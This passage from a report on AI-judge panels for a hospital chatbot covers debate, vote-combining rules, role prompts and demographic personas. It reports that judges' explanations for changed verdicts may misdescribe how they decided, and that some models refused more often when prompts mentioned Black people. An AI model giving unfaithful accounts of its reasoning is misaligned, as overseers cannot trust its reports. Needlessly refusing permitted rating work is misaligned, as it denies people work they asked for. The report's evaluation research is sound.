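The clearest evidence on how discussion affects agreement comes from *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, October 2026), which used three copies of a model with no roles and repeated this with three small open models. In a control called reflection, each copy reconsidered its own answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the others. This separates the effect of reading other answers from the effect of extra rounds of reconsideration.

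Three rounds of discussion improved accuracy over a vote on the first answers by about one percentage point for two of the models and by half a point for the third, where the result was inconclusive. Discussion also led to more errors that no dissenting vote could reveal, since the share of questions on which all three copies gave the same wrong answer was 3.1, 3.6 and 7.4 points higher than with reflection.

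Groups that began split two to one and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. Lindqvist's objection to D would probably fail in such a group, although a specific, checkable fact may persuade better than the average argument. Batra and colleagues also ran discussions for twelve rounds. On questions where the three copies had initially disagreed, they were then worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection.

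The reasons a judge gives for changing its verdict can also be misleading. Batra and colleagues stopped copies immediately after they had read the others' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Among copies that went on to change their answer, between 48.5% and 65.4% already gave the new answer at that point, depending on the model, compared with 12.6% to 35.4% in reflection. If Okafor's run produces a paragraph explaining why it now agrees with the plain judge, that paragraph may not describe how it reached the verdict.

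The way a message's source is described also affects how readily a model adopts its answer. In one experiment on three models, describing the source as having a strong record on similar questions, instead of a poor one, multiplied the odds of the reader choosing the source's answer over its own previous one by about 1.8, 2.4 and 6.7. Describing the source as a tenured professor, instead of an ordinary member of the public, multiplied the odds by only about 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2. "Hospital pharmacist" is closer to a status than to a track record, so it may carry little weight on some models and a good deal on others. It makes sense to remove names and job titles from the messages that judges read, so that they assess Lindqvist's point about the dose on its merits.

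These models had 8 to 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less likely to change their positions. The prompts also didn't assign roles. A role that instructs a model to keep looking for faults could slow the move towards agreement, but Ji's error correlations give little reason to expect this.

### Majority, average and veto

Whether or not the judges talk to each other, the hospital needs a rule for combining their verdicts. With the same three verdicts, an answer can pass under one rule and fail under another.

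Suppose the judges score D at 7, 7 and 2, where the 2 is Lindqvist's, and the hospital publishes anything that scores at least 6. D passes if the scores are combined by median, which is 7, or by majority vote, since two of the three scores reach 6. It fails if they are combined by mean, which is 5.3. The median and the majority vote prevent one unusually harsh judge from deciding the result, even when that judge is the only one who noticed an overdose.

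*DLawBench* (2026), which tests models in legal consultations, shows how often the choice between the median and the mean matters. Its panels of three judges use the median, so that two judges can overrule one who is unusually strict or lenient. With scores of 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67, a value that no judge gave. In a comparison of the two rules on 168,383 sets of three scores, switching to the mean would have changed more than half of the scores by over 0.05 in the two categories that call for the most professional judgement.

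The median also works poorly under a severity shift. In the table of scores for all six answers, Okafor's score is never higher than either of the others, so the median always equals the lower of the plain judge's score and Lindqvist's. Okafor could rank the answers in a completely different order without changing the result, as long as the scores stayed low. Subtracting each judge's average before taking the median avoids this.

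A veto lets one judge block an answer. Ji's panel had one, but it could rarely take effect. The program first checked whether at least two roles had accepted the claim, then whether at least two had rejected it, and only then whether the sceptic had vetoed it. Three judges choosing between two verdicts always produce a majority, so the veto could matter only when a role gave some other verdict, such as an abstention. The sceptic could not stop a claim that the advocate and the domain expert both accepted, and their correlated errors made it likely that they would agree even when they were wrong. A hospital that wants Lindqvist to be able to block an unsafe dose has to check for her objection before it counts the votes.

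Letting any judge veto an answer catches more unsafe answers but also causes more false alarms. Suppose each of three judges objects to 60% of unsafe answers and 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. With a veto, the panel blocks 94% of unsafe answers ($1 - 0.4^3$) and 27% of safe ones ($1 - 0.9^3$). With a majority vote, it blocks 65% and 3%. If the judges always err together, both rules block 60% and 10%, the same as one judge. Roles played by one model are likely to be closer to this case than to independence, so a veto will probably add less safety and cause fewer false alarms than the first calculation suggests.

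Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, measured this trade-off with a panel of three different models checking claims against evidence. Each judge could support a claim, refute it, or report that the evidence conflicted. Under a majority vote, two judges who had picked a side could outvote the one who saw a conflict, and the panel recognised 77% of the conflicting cases. A stricter rule let the panel pick a side only if no judge had reported a conflict. This raised the figure to 89% but lowered accuracy on claims with clear evidence from 78% to 67%. In Xu's sample, that meant 18 more conflicts recognised and 11 more clear claims judged wrongly. Whether the stricter rule is better depends on how much harm each error does. For a chatbot that gives advice about blood thinners, holding back a safe answer probably does much less harm than publishing a dangerous one.

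One way to limit false alarms is to accept a veto only when the objection passes a check. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar procedure. An advocate and a challenger separately proposed quotations from the evidence. A program confirmed that the quotations were genuine, and an auditor assessed what each one established without knowing which side it was meant to support. The program reached a verdict only if enough quotations passed both checks, and otherwise abstained.

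Of 300 claims, this procedure alone got 164 right, and a single judge on the same model got 186 right. The procedure abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the judge got right. Pavlíček and colleagues then used the judge's verdict wherever the procedure had abstained. This combination got 195 claims right, 31 more than the procedure alone, without any further runs. But a majority vote of five plain runs, each with the evidence in a different order, got 196 right at a similar cost.

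The hospital could check an objection simply by requiring Lindqvist to quote the dose and comparing that dose with a reference table. An objection that fails the check can still go to a human pharmacist, but it shouldn't block the answer automatically.

### Weighting the votes and reporting the split

Giving better or more confident judges more weight has limited benefit when the judges share their errors. Kohli tried established weighting methods on the panel of nine models. The methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent judges, even when they could use the correct answers to set the weights.

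The evidence on weighting votes by confidence is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people and models judged debates, and confidence weighting was the best way to combine several judges in both groups. Even so, most of the methods tested did not significantly improve the models' results, and neither did going from three judges to seven. In Ji's panel, the confidence that roles reported after discussion correlated only weakly (0.10) with being right. Verdicts with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those between 0.6 and 0.7, so weighting by confidence could easily have made that panel worse.

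Confidence may also track the quality of reasoning more closely in some roles than in others. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) had an advocate argue for an essay's score and a critic challenge the argument. It measured confidence by the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote, and had another model rate the reasoning. The average correlation between confidence and rated quality was 0.335 for the advocate and 0.177 for the critic. The study used one small model and one task, so the result is preliminary, but it suggests testing confidence separately for each role before using it as a weight. Otherwise the rule may give the critic the wrong weight.

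The hospital can also report how the judges split instead of reporting only a single verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* proposes a scheme for three judges in which a unanimous verdict counts as high confidence, a two-to-one split as medium, and a three-way split as low. The scheme is easy to use, but the confidence labels need testing against trusted marks.

If the judges discuss the answers, the split should come from their verdicts before the discussion. By round twelve of Batra and colleagues' discussions, 94% to 99% of the initially divided groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% under reflection. Nearly every verdict after discussion would therefore have received the "high confidence" label. For answer D, a useful record would show that two judges passed it, that one failed it for the eight-gram dose, and whether any of them changed their verdict after discussion.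 A pharmacist can check that objection in a minute, even if all three judges later agreed to publish.

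## Whether roles notice faults that a single judge misses

That pharmacist needs only one judge to mention the eight grams in order to have an objection to check. Suppose each run of a judge has a one-in-ten chance of mentioning the overdose. In ten runs, a majority will almost never object to D and the average score will barely move, but there is a 65% chance that at least one run mentions the overdose ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). Extra judges can therefore help list problems even when they don't improve the score.

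Software reviewers tried using roles to find more faults long before AI judges existed. In perspective-based reading, each reviewer reads a software document as a user, a designer or a tester, following a scenario written for that perspective. Regnell, in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, states the method's assumption that several perspectives together detect more defects than the same amount of reading from one. Tests of AI judges need the same comparison, between several roles and an equal amount of judging from one.

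### How a list of faults grows

Suppose fault $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of appearing in one run's comments, and the runs are independent. The expected number of distinct faults after $N$ runs is

$$\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

If a judge mentions each of ten obvious faults in half its runs and each of a hundred obscure faults in 2% of its runs, one run lists 7 faults on average, eight runs together list 25 different faults, and thirty-two list 58. The first eight runs find nearly all the obvious faults, so almost everything added later is obscure. The list grows without any roles because identical judges comment on different things from run to run.

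A role can help by changing the probabilities. Suppose the plain judge mentions the dose in D in 10% of runs, and in 60% of runs it mentions that F has no advice for someone who has already taken ibuprofen. For Lindqvist, the figures are 80% and 20%. With two runs to spend, the hospital can expect:

| Two runs | Dose in D | Gap in F | Faults found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and plain | 19% | 84% | 1.03 |
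| Lindqvist and Lindqvist | 96% | 36% | 1.32 |
| Plain and Lindqvist | 82% | 68% | 1.50 |

The mixed pair does best because each judge tends to mention faults the other misses. If Lindqvist were as likely as the plain judge to mention each fault, all three pairs would find the same number of faults, even if the comments were worded very differently. Invented faults add up just as real ones do, so someone has to check the list.

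### Thirty-two roles and 960 conversations

In April 2026 Jung and Na measured how the score and the list of issues change as a panel grows. Each judge talked to the chatbot under test in character. After every turn, the judge wrote a diary entry, hidden from the chatbot, with a score, the reasons for it and any issues. The 32 roles included a retired nurse, a mechanic and a chief technology officer; 8 were experts, 17 had intermediate expertise and 7 were novices. Each role had a personality profile and levels of trust, frustration and fatigue that changed during the conversation.

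The 15 tasks covered five areas, including healthcare and online shopping, at three levels of complexity. Every role did every task once, for 480 conversations. Jung and Na then repeated all 480 with a different judge model and a different chatbot, bringing the total to 960.

The scores of 0.4 and 0.8 for the same login guide came from two such diary entries. An average of 0.6 would hide the expert's complaint that the chatbot ignored an error code and the novice's complaint that an explanation was missing. The expert role could make its complaint only because it had typed the code into the conversation. The hospital's judges read six fixed answers, so their roles can't reveal faults by changing what the chatbot is asked.

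For the scores, Jung and Na used a reliability coefficient, the share of the variation in a panel's average scores that comes from real differences between tasks. For $k$ judges it is

$$R_k = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{task}} + \sigma^2_{\text{other}}/k}$$

With the first pair of models, differences between tasks made up 29% of the variation in individual scores, and everything else made up 71%. One judge therefore has a reliability of 0.29, and four together have $0.29/(0.29 + 0.71/4) = 0.62$. The number of distinct findings closely followed the curve $7.8 \times N^{0.69}$.

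| Judges | Reliability of the average score | Distinct findings, from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 20 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 33 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 53 |
| 32 | 0.93 | 85 |

Going from 16 judges to 32 raises reliability by only 0.06 but adds about 32 findings. Jung and Na describe reliability as growing with the logarithm of panel size, which would mean the same gain from every doubling. That is a good approximation over this range, but the gains in the table shrink, and reliability cannot exceed 1. The number of findings grows by a factor of about 1.6 with each doubling. Jung and Na report that eight judges reach 82% of the reliability of 32 judges but only 42% of the findings.

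A reliable score can still be wrong. These estimates are also imprecise because they come from only 15 tasks, and for four judges the margin of error runs from 0.16 to 0.86.

The number of findings depends on how duplicates are removed. An embedding model turned each finding into a vector, and a program merged groups whose average cosine similarity was at least 0.65. With 32 judges, this removed about three-quarters of the observations. Thresholds between 0.60 and 0.70 give exponents from 0.62 to 0.76, and thresholds between 0.50 and 0.80 give exponents from 0.47 to 0.90. Growth slows at every threshold, but the exponent of 0.69 depends partly on the threshold Jung and Na chose.

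Merging findings by similarity can also combine faults that need different corrections, such as "the paracetamol limit is too high" and "regular paracetamol can strengthen warfarin". Jung and Na acknowledge that they did not check whether the findings were real faults.

### What the roles contributed

Jung and Na also ran 32 identical agents with no roles through all 15 tasks. Reliability rose from 0.30 to 0.93, and the exponent for findings was 0.67. So roles don't account for the shape of either curve, as the calculation with obvious and obscure faults suggests. But the exponent measures only how fast findings grow with panel size, so a panel with roles could find twice as many faults at every size and still have the same exponent. Jung and Na give no total for the panel without roles, so this control can't show whether roles improved coverage.

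A smaller experiment compared four set-ups on three tasks, with eight conversations per task in each.

| Set-up | Findings per conversation | Spread of scores (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured roles | 13.2 | 0.087 |
| Simple role prompts | 9.0 | 0.160 |
| No role | 8.6 | 0.164 |
| One agent repeated eight times | 12.8 | 0.151 |

Jung and Na's main result is that structured roles gave 47% more findings than simple role prompts, with 46% less spread. Compared with no role, structured roles gave 53% more findings, while simple role prompts, which are closest to what most people would write, gave only 5% more.

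One agent repeated eight times produced nearly as many findings per conversation as eight different roles. If that agent had the full structured set-up, as seems likely from its count, most of the gain came from the personality profile, emotional state and memory that every structured agent has, and very little from the differences between roles. The counts include duplicates, so eight roles may still have found more distinct faults than eight copies of one role. The experiment didn't measure this.

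The smaller spread is useful to anyone who wants a steady score, but it is odd for a method meant to add diversity, because judges with different standards should give more varied scores. The experiment was also small enough for chance to matter. The largest gap between experts and novices, about one standard deviation, appeared in the condition with no roles, where nothing should have made any agent an expert.

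The main experiment gives a better idea of how much of the apparent diversity is noise. Stable differences in harshness between roles explained 0.3% of the variance in scores with one pair of models and 1.0% with the other. Differences between tasks explained 24% to 29%. Jung and Na attribute the remaining 71% to 75% mainly to roles probing different aspects of the chatbot, so that their errors cancel in the average. But each role did each task only once, so this remainder combines the role's effect on a particular task with ordinary variation between runs.

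A repeat test can separate stable differences between roles from noise. All 32 roles judged one task twice, and their two sets of scores correlated at 0.003. If the mechanic reliably judged that task more harshly than the nurse did, the difference should have shown up both times. The best estimate is therefore that all the variation between roles on that task was noise. With only 32 pairs of scores, the margin of error is about 0.35 in either direction, so up to a third of the variation could be stable. The average of all 32 scores changed by only 0.03, as expected if noise averages out. A role's findings might repeat better than its scores, but that would need a separate test.

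The evidence that expertise made a difference is better. The 8 experts raised issues in 114 categories, compared with 60 for the 7 novices. Another model that was not shown the roles scored the experts' conversations slightly lower (0.909 against 0.934), which suggests that the experts had asked the chatbot harder questions. On a task about intermittent timeouts, for instance, the expert began by naming the affected services and a pattern that recurred every six to seven hours, while the novice said only that the account kept timing out. The difference in scores between experts and novices almost vanished when a weaker model played the roles.

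When weaker models scored each conversation and listed its issues, the findings fell from 13.2 to 7.7 per conversation, a larger drop than from removing the roles. Both authors work for the company MPhora and designed the structured roles they tested. An independent group could settle the main question by counting the distinct, confirmed faults from 32 conversations with roles and 32 without.

### What plain reruns find

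Research on software bugs shows more clearly what repeated runs achieve without roles, because the findings can be checked against an independent list of faults. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents search 20 code repositories and compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers later fixed. Between two runs of the same model, on average only 57% of one run's findings appeared in the other for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 63% for Muse Spark 1.3. A single run of Muse Spark found 15.9% of the fixed bugs on average, while five runs together found 26.7%, more than the best single run of any model (20.8%).

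*SWR-Bench* (2025) reports a similar result for code review, where merging ten reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the share of known defects found from about 14% to 30%. F1, which also penalises false alarms, rose by 44%. If the hospital's five roles find two-thirds more faults than one plain run, they have only matched the gain from five plain runs in *PROBE*.

Rerunning a model doesn't remove its blind spots. Other models found a bug only 5% of the time when none of nine Luna runs had found it, compared with 87% when all nine had. The agents also found a different mix of bugs from the one maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes, while missing code for a supported kind of input made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. A panel of AI judges, whose verdicts largely matched a human check, rated most of the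 agents' findings as real bugs.

A role might be most useful for finding the kinds of fault that plain reruns miss. The hospital could compare the plain judge's comments with a pharmacist's on the same answers, then write a role or checklist for the kinds of fault that only the pharmacist noticed. Paina and colleagues did not test roles, so this is only a suggestion.

The obvious alternative to role prompts is to use a different model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their combined findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. One review from each of two models caught 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews from the first model caught 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews from the second model, so the gain may have come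 from the second model being stronger. The records for the first model also lack its raw output, and Song describes them as unverified.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026), a study of AI reviewers for hardware designs, also recommends combining different models rather than rerunning one, and measuring how often reviewers reject correct designs. Roles need the same measurement, because a role that objects to everything will have high coverage.

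### Which ideas a role brings up

A September 2026 study asked how far a role changes what a model thinks to mention. Wigler and Tsfasman (2026), in *Reach Into The CHOIR*, had nine models write ranked lists of up to 25 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts, such as "Name one meaning of life." The models did this repeatedly, both without a role and in five invented identities. A program grouped answers with the same meaning and scored each idea by how often and how high it appeared:

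$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \frac{L_j - R_j + 1}{L_j}$$

Here $N$ is the number of lists, $L_j$ is the length of list $j$, and $R_j$ is the idea's rank in that list. Lists without the idea add nothing to the sum. With three lists of 25, an idea that ranks first in one, thirteenth in another and is missing from the third scores $(1 + 0.52 + 0)/3 = 0.51$.

Wigler and Tsfasman then tried to identify the model and the role from these scores alone. They identified the model 87.7% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing among nine. They identified the role only 10.1% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing among five, apparently because the closest match was usually the same model in another role. When they compared roles within a single model, they were right 32.3% of the time. Removing ideas that resembled the identity's own wording lowered this to 28.4% with the strictest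 filter, still above chance.

A role therefore changes which ideas come up, but each model's own habits remain much easier to recognise. These identities were 10,000 to 30,000 characters long, so a one-sentence role could have a different effect. The shift also fits Yao's finding that roles produced fewer but more widely spread opinions.

Giving different models the same identity made their lists more alike on 82 of the 100 prompts. A panel of several models could therefore lose some variety if every model is told to act as a hospital pharmacist.

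An instruction to be thorough and push beyond first instincts, with no role, also produced many new ideas. On 65 of the prompts, more than half of its ideas were missing from the lists made with the basic instruction, although more runs of the basic instruction would probably have added some of them. New ideas also aren't necessarily better. When 25 people picked from mixed lists without knowing the source, they chose ideas from the role lists 129 times out of 300, compared with about 133 expected by chance.

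### More depth, less obedience

In a larger comparison in November 2026, *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues examined how roles affect the quality of a model's work. They took real requests in which users had given a chatbot a role, and wrote a matching version of each without it. Eight models responded to both versions in conversations of up to five turns. An AI judge marked the responses against a checklist, and a program tested whether they obeyed explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a required phrase. The models were doing tasks rather than judging other work, but a critique also needs depth and has to follow instructions.

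The table gives the change that the role caused for five of the models, in percentage points of each scale.

| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable procedure | Obeyed all explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |

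Three smaller Qwen models had results much like those of the largest. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gained no depth, also played the roles in Jung and Na's first set of conversations.

One example, close to what the hospital wants from Lindqvist, was a request for code to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction method. With "as a data scientist" added to the request, the response included a warning that giving fluids aggressively, which is standard for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury because of swelling. Ji and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a role brings out such a warning.

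Part of the improvement came from longer responses. In the Qwen family, the gain in depth was 0.97 points on a five-point scale, but only 0.46 among pairs of similar length. The gain in procedure fell from 0.69 to 0.23. The size of the effect also depended on the judge. On 200 pairs of responses, the gain in depth was 0.35 points with a Qwen judge and 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8.

Unsupported details, such as invented statistics or institutions, became slightly more common in most models. This increase disappeared once Ji and colleagues adjusted for length, so it probably occurred because longer, more specific responses have more room for invention. In a judge's comments, such a detail could be a nonexistent fault or a false reason for a real one.

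The drop in instruction-following is the most solid result, because it occurred in all eight models, a program measured it, and length did not explain it. Gemini 3 Flash followed every explicit instruction in 89% of cases without a role and in 60% with one. Compliance fell most for instructions about content, such as required or forbidden words, and less for those about the outer format. A judge given a pharmacist role may therefore put its score in the right place but leave out something it was told to include.

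This is a risk for the version of the Okafor prompt that lists what to check, because that version works only if the model writes down every instruction a reader could act on. When the hospital runs those checks with and without the role, it should count the steps the model completes each time as well as the faults it finds. If the model leaves out the line about paracetamol when playing the retired appeals judge, it may miss the overdose in D.

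## Whether a role can stand in for a group or a particular person

Eight grams of paracetamol a day is too much no matter who reads the answer, but whether answer B's single curt sentence is rude depends on the reader. Some visitors to the hospital's website will like the brevity, and others will feel dismissed. If the hospital adds the role of a 70-year-old woman to its panel to learn how visitors like her will react, the role is useful only to the extent that its verdicts match theirs.

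### Matching the spread of ratings

Matching a group's average isn't enough where its members legitimately disagree, so Occhipinti and colleagues compared whole spreads of ratings, using the earth mover's distance. If the ratings are earth piled on the points of a scale, the distance is the amount of earth that has to move to turn one set of piles into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. For a five-point scale on which the judge gives point $j$ the share $p_j$ and people give it the share $q_j$, the distance and the resulting match score are

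$$\text{EMD} = \sum_{k=1}^{4}\left|\sum_{j\le k}p_j-\sum_{j\le k}q_j\right|, \qquad s = 1-\frac{\text{EMD}}{4}$$

The score $s$ is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two sets of ratings sit at opposite ends of the scale.

Four men and four women rated one Reddit comment for offensiveness on a five-point scale from 0 to 1. Two men chose the second point and two the third, while two women chose the lowest point, one the third and one the highest. Both groups average 0.375. The cumulative shares at the first four points are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 for the men and 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75 for the women. The differences are 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to a distance of 1. A judge that reproduced the men's ratings exactly would score 1 against the men but only 0.75 against the women.

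Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models in the study, scored 0.91 against the men's ratings when its prompt described a man, and 0.67 against the women's ratings when its prompt described a woman. With the woman's profile, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", which only half of the women chose, and almost none on the top point of the scale. Both profiles improved on the plain judge, which scores 0.76 against the men's ratings and 0.64 against the women's by the same calculation. But these figures come from a single comment, rated by four men and four women.

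### Whose ratings a plain judge reproduces

The full study, from September 2026, covered 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of workplace emails and the intimacy of tweets. 971 people had already rated these 7,210 texts. Each model rated the texts without a profile and then with profiles that named one or two of the human rater's gender, age, race and education.

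Without a profile, the models came closest to the ratings of White and college-educated people. Instruction-tuned models matched White raters better than Black raters by 0.047 on average, as if about a fifth of the ratings were one step further out. For base models, the gap was 0.089. The models matched men and women about equally well. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

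The sizes of these gaps are not reliable, because a spread of five ratings is easier to match than a single rating, and many texts had only one Black or Asian rater. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one rating per group for each text, the gaps shrank, but every instruction-tuned model still matched White raters better than Black ones. The pattern also varied by task. When rating offensiveness, nine of the twelve instruction-tuned models were closest to people without a college education.

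Sun, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, found the same racial gap in nine models, including GPT-4. Their result is not fully independent support, because they used the same collection of offensiveness and politeness ratings. Still, a hospital that uses a plain judge as its "average reader" may get reactions closer to those of some readers than others. The hospital could try to correct this by telling the judge whom to represent.

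### What a demographic profile changes

A profile slightly improved the match for ten of the eleven base models, by 0.014 on average, and for every race, gender and education group. Among the twelve instruction-tuned models, it helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two, so the average effect was close to zero.

That average combines gains for some groups with losses for others. Profiles moved instruction-tuned models towards the ratings of White people and men, and away from those of Black people, Asian people and women. The largest loss was for Black raters, whose ratings a model matched less well, by 0.033, when told to answer as a Black person than when given no profile. On offensiveness, the loss was 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30% of the ratings one step in the wrong direction. For a profile of a Black woman, it was 0.087. No minority profile made the match worse on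 politeness, which brought the overall average closer to zero.

Occhipinti and colleagues then compared how far each profile moved the average rating with how far the group really differs from all raters. These are the figures for offensiveness, on the scale from 0 to 1:

| Profile | Real difference | Shift in base models | Shift in instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.005 | +0.080 |
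| Woman | +0.003 | −0.026 | +0.039 |
| Asian | −0.003 | −0.031 | +0.010 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.044 | −0.004 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.070 | −0.026 |

The Black profile moved instruction-tuned models' ratings in the right direction but about 50% too far. The Woman profile raised ratings, although women's ratings hardly differ from the average. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile triggers an expectation about how a group reacts rather than reproducing the group's actual judgement.

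The overshoot can't explain the whole loss for Black raters. A judge that started at the overall human average would have ended 0.028 too high instead of 0.052 too low, a smaller error. The profile probably did harm because these models already rated the comments high enough without it. Base models rated offensiveness too high, so almost anything that lowered their ratings helped. On politeness, the models started far too low, at 0.38 against a human average of 0.58, and profiles helped mainly by raising the ratings. The Asian profile also raised them, although Asian raters find the emails less polite than average. Much of the apparent improvement in representation is therefore a shift in severity that happens to go in the right direction.

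Subtracting one profile's shift from another's removes whatever the two shifts have in common. On offensiveness, Black raters score 0.070 higher than White raters. The two profiles differ by 0.075 in base models and by 0.106 in instruction-tuned ones, so the models seem to capture some of this difference, and the instruction-tuned ones exaggerate it. But on politeness, Black raters score 0.029 higher than White raters, while the profiles differ by 0.032 and 0.048 in the opposite direction. The hospital would need ratings from real people to tell which case it was in.

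The harm to Black raters persisted in both of the study's checks for differences in the spread of ratings. An interview format, which reduces stereotyped wording in other tasks, made results worse for instruction-tuned models, with a negative effect for all sixteen groups.

Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from profiles. Base models respond better to profiles, but they start 0.077 behind instruction-tuned models and gain only 0.014. These results all come from English texts and open models, and a larger commercial model might behave differently.

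### How much a profile could add

An older study also gives reason to expect little from demographic profiles. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024), Hu and Collier measured how much of the variation in human ratings depends on who the rater is. They took ten sets of ratings whose raters had given details about themselves, mostly demographics but in some cases also attitudes and habits, and used a regression to separate the effect of these details from the effect of the text.

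The details explained 10.6% of the variance in one set and less than 10% in the other nine, including less than 5% in seven of them. In the collection that Occhipinti and colleagues later used, they explained 2.9% of the variance for offensiveness and 1.4% for politeness.

The text itself explained about 29% of the variance in offensiveness ratings. If you already knew the average rating for each comment, learning a person's demographics would therefore reduce the typical error in predicting their rating by only about 2%. Most of the remaining variation comes from differences between people with the same profile, or from people rating inconsistently. Hu and Collier's regression added up the effect of each demographic detail separately, so a method that captured the effects of combinations of details could do somewhat better.

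By contrast, similar details explained 72% of the variance in how Americans said they voted in the 2012 presidential election. Hu and Collier also tried profiles on a range of survey questions and found that profiles helped more when such details mattered more. The best model captured 81% of the variance that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. Models can evidently use an informative profile, but for most rating tasks profiles carry very little information.

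A small effect on individual ratings can still matter for a group. If older visitors rate a chatbot half a point lower on average, the hospital may want to know, even though age barely predicts any one visitor's rating. The hospital can run the same regression before writing any profiles if it has some human ratings. If age explains 1% of the variance, a panel of profiles that vary by age is unlikely to be worth the trouble.

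### Modest gains and null results

Some early studies found that profiles helped. Hu and Collier gave six models the real profile of each rater on four of their datasets. On the three with graded ratings, the average error fell by 0.05 to 0.22 points, mostly on a five-point scale. Much of this improvement came from weak models. On one set of toxicity ratings, Llama 2 70B's error fell from 1.70 to 0.91, while the error of GPT-4, the strongest model, rose from 0.70 to 0.74. On another, the average error fell by 0.22, but the predictions explained no more of the variation in human ratings than before, as would happen if the profiles had only shifted the models' overall severity.

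*Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested 17 models on seven datasets. In the two best models, profiles raised accuracy by three to eight points on toxicity and sentiment but lowered it by one to five points on stance, the task of deciding which side a text takes.

Those gains probably don't come from representing the raters. Only two datasets included the raters' own profiles. For the other five, Beck and colleagues borrowed profiles from one of the toxicity datasets, and accuracy still rose on some of those five. They also compared a majority vote over several profiles with one answer from the plain prompt, so part of the gain may come from having more votes.

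When the two best models used each rater's real profile to predict that rater's own answer, they gained one to four points but were still wrong more than half the time. Just rewording the instruction changed up to 35% of the predictions.

Sun and colleagues found no consistent benefit from naming a race in the question. It helped GPT-3.5 predict how offensive Black people would find a comment, but had no effect on GPT-4. When the models predicted politeness ratings, it increased both models' errors for Black raters. Some models also refused more often to rate comments when the prompt mentioned Black people, so the hospital should count refusals separately for each profile.

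The studies are easier to reconcile if a profile mostly moves a model's ratings up or down. A profile would then help a model that was too harsh or too mild and hurt one that was about right. Any test of a profile therefore needs a control that uses a few human ratings to correct the plain judge's severity. This correction takes less effort than a profile and may do as much good.

### Predicting only the average

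Models seem much better at predicting a group's average judgement than its spread. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. At least fifty people from each group had rated the comment, and the correct answer was the share of them who found it toxic.

For the women's ratings, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. Models also estimated the percentage more accurately than people did, including people estimating for their own group.

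A model can compete with a very small human sample while being far from right, because such samples are poor estimates. Suppose 60% of women find a comment toxic. One woman's answer is either 0% or 100%, so its expected squared error is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. The average of four women's answers has an expected squared error of 0.06. A model that is wrong by 25 percentage points has a squared error of $0.25^2 = 0.0625$, about the same as the four-woman average.

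A model can also do well on this task without capturing anything specific to women's judgements, if most people agree on which comments are toxic. In a separate test of sensitivity to group differences, Amin and colleagues found a case where people still did better than models. They also expect models to do worse on rare or narrowly defined groups, which appear less often in training data. Longer reasoning could lower a model's accuracy, apparently because the model began applying a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people would answer.

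If the hospital has nobody over 70 to ask, it can reasonably ask a model what percentage of people over 70 would find the answer rude. This suits the purpose better than asking the model for a single verdict as an invented 70-year-old. Once the hospital has thirty real answers from people over 70, it no longer needs the model's estimate.

### A person's own past judgements

If demographics reveal so little about how an individual judges, the obvious alternative is to show the model that person's past judgements. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this in *PersonaJudge*, using 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators. The annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, and either preferred one reply or chose neutral. For each annotator and task, He and colleagues set aside 60 judgements for testing and drew one to eight examples for the model from the other 40.

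Some prompts gave only the annotator's choices. Others also included either a log of what the annotator had clicked on and for how long, or the reasons the annotator had given aloud while watching a replay of their own session.

| Prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, no examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past choices and click log | 45.7% | 49.2% |
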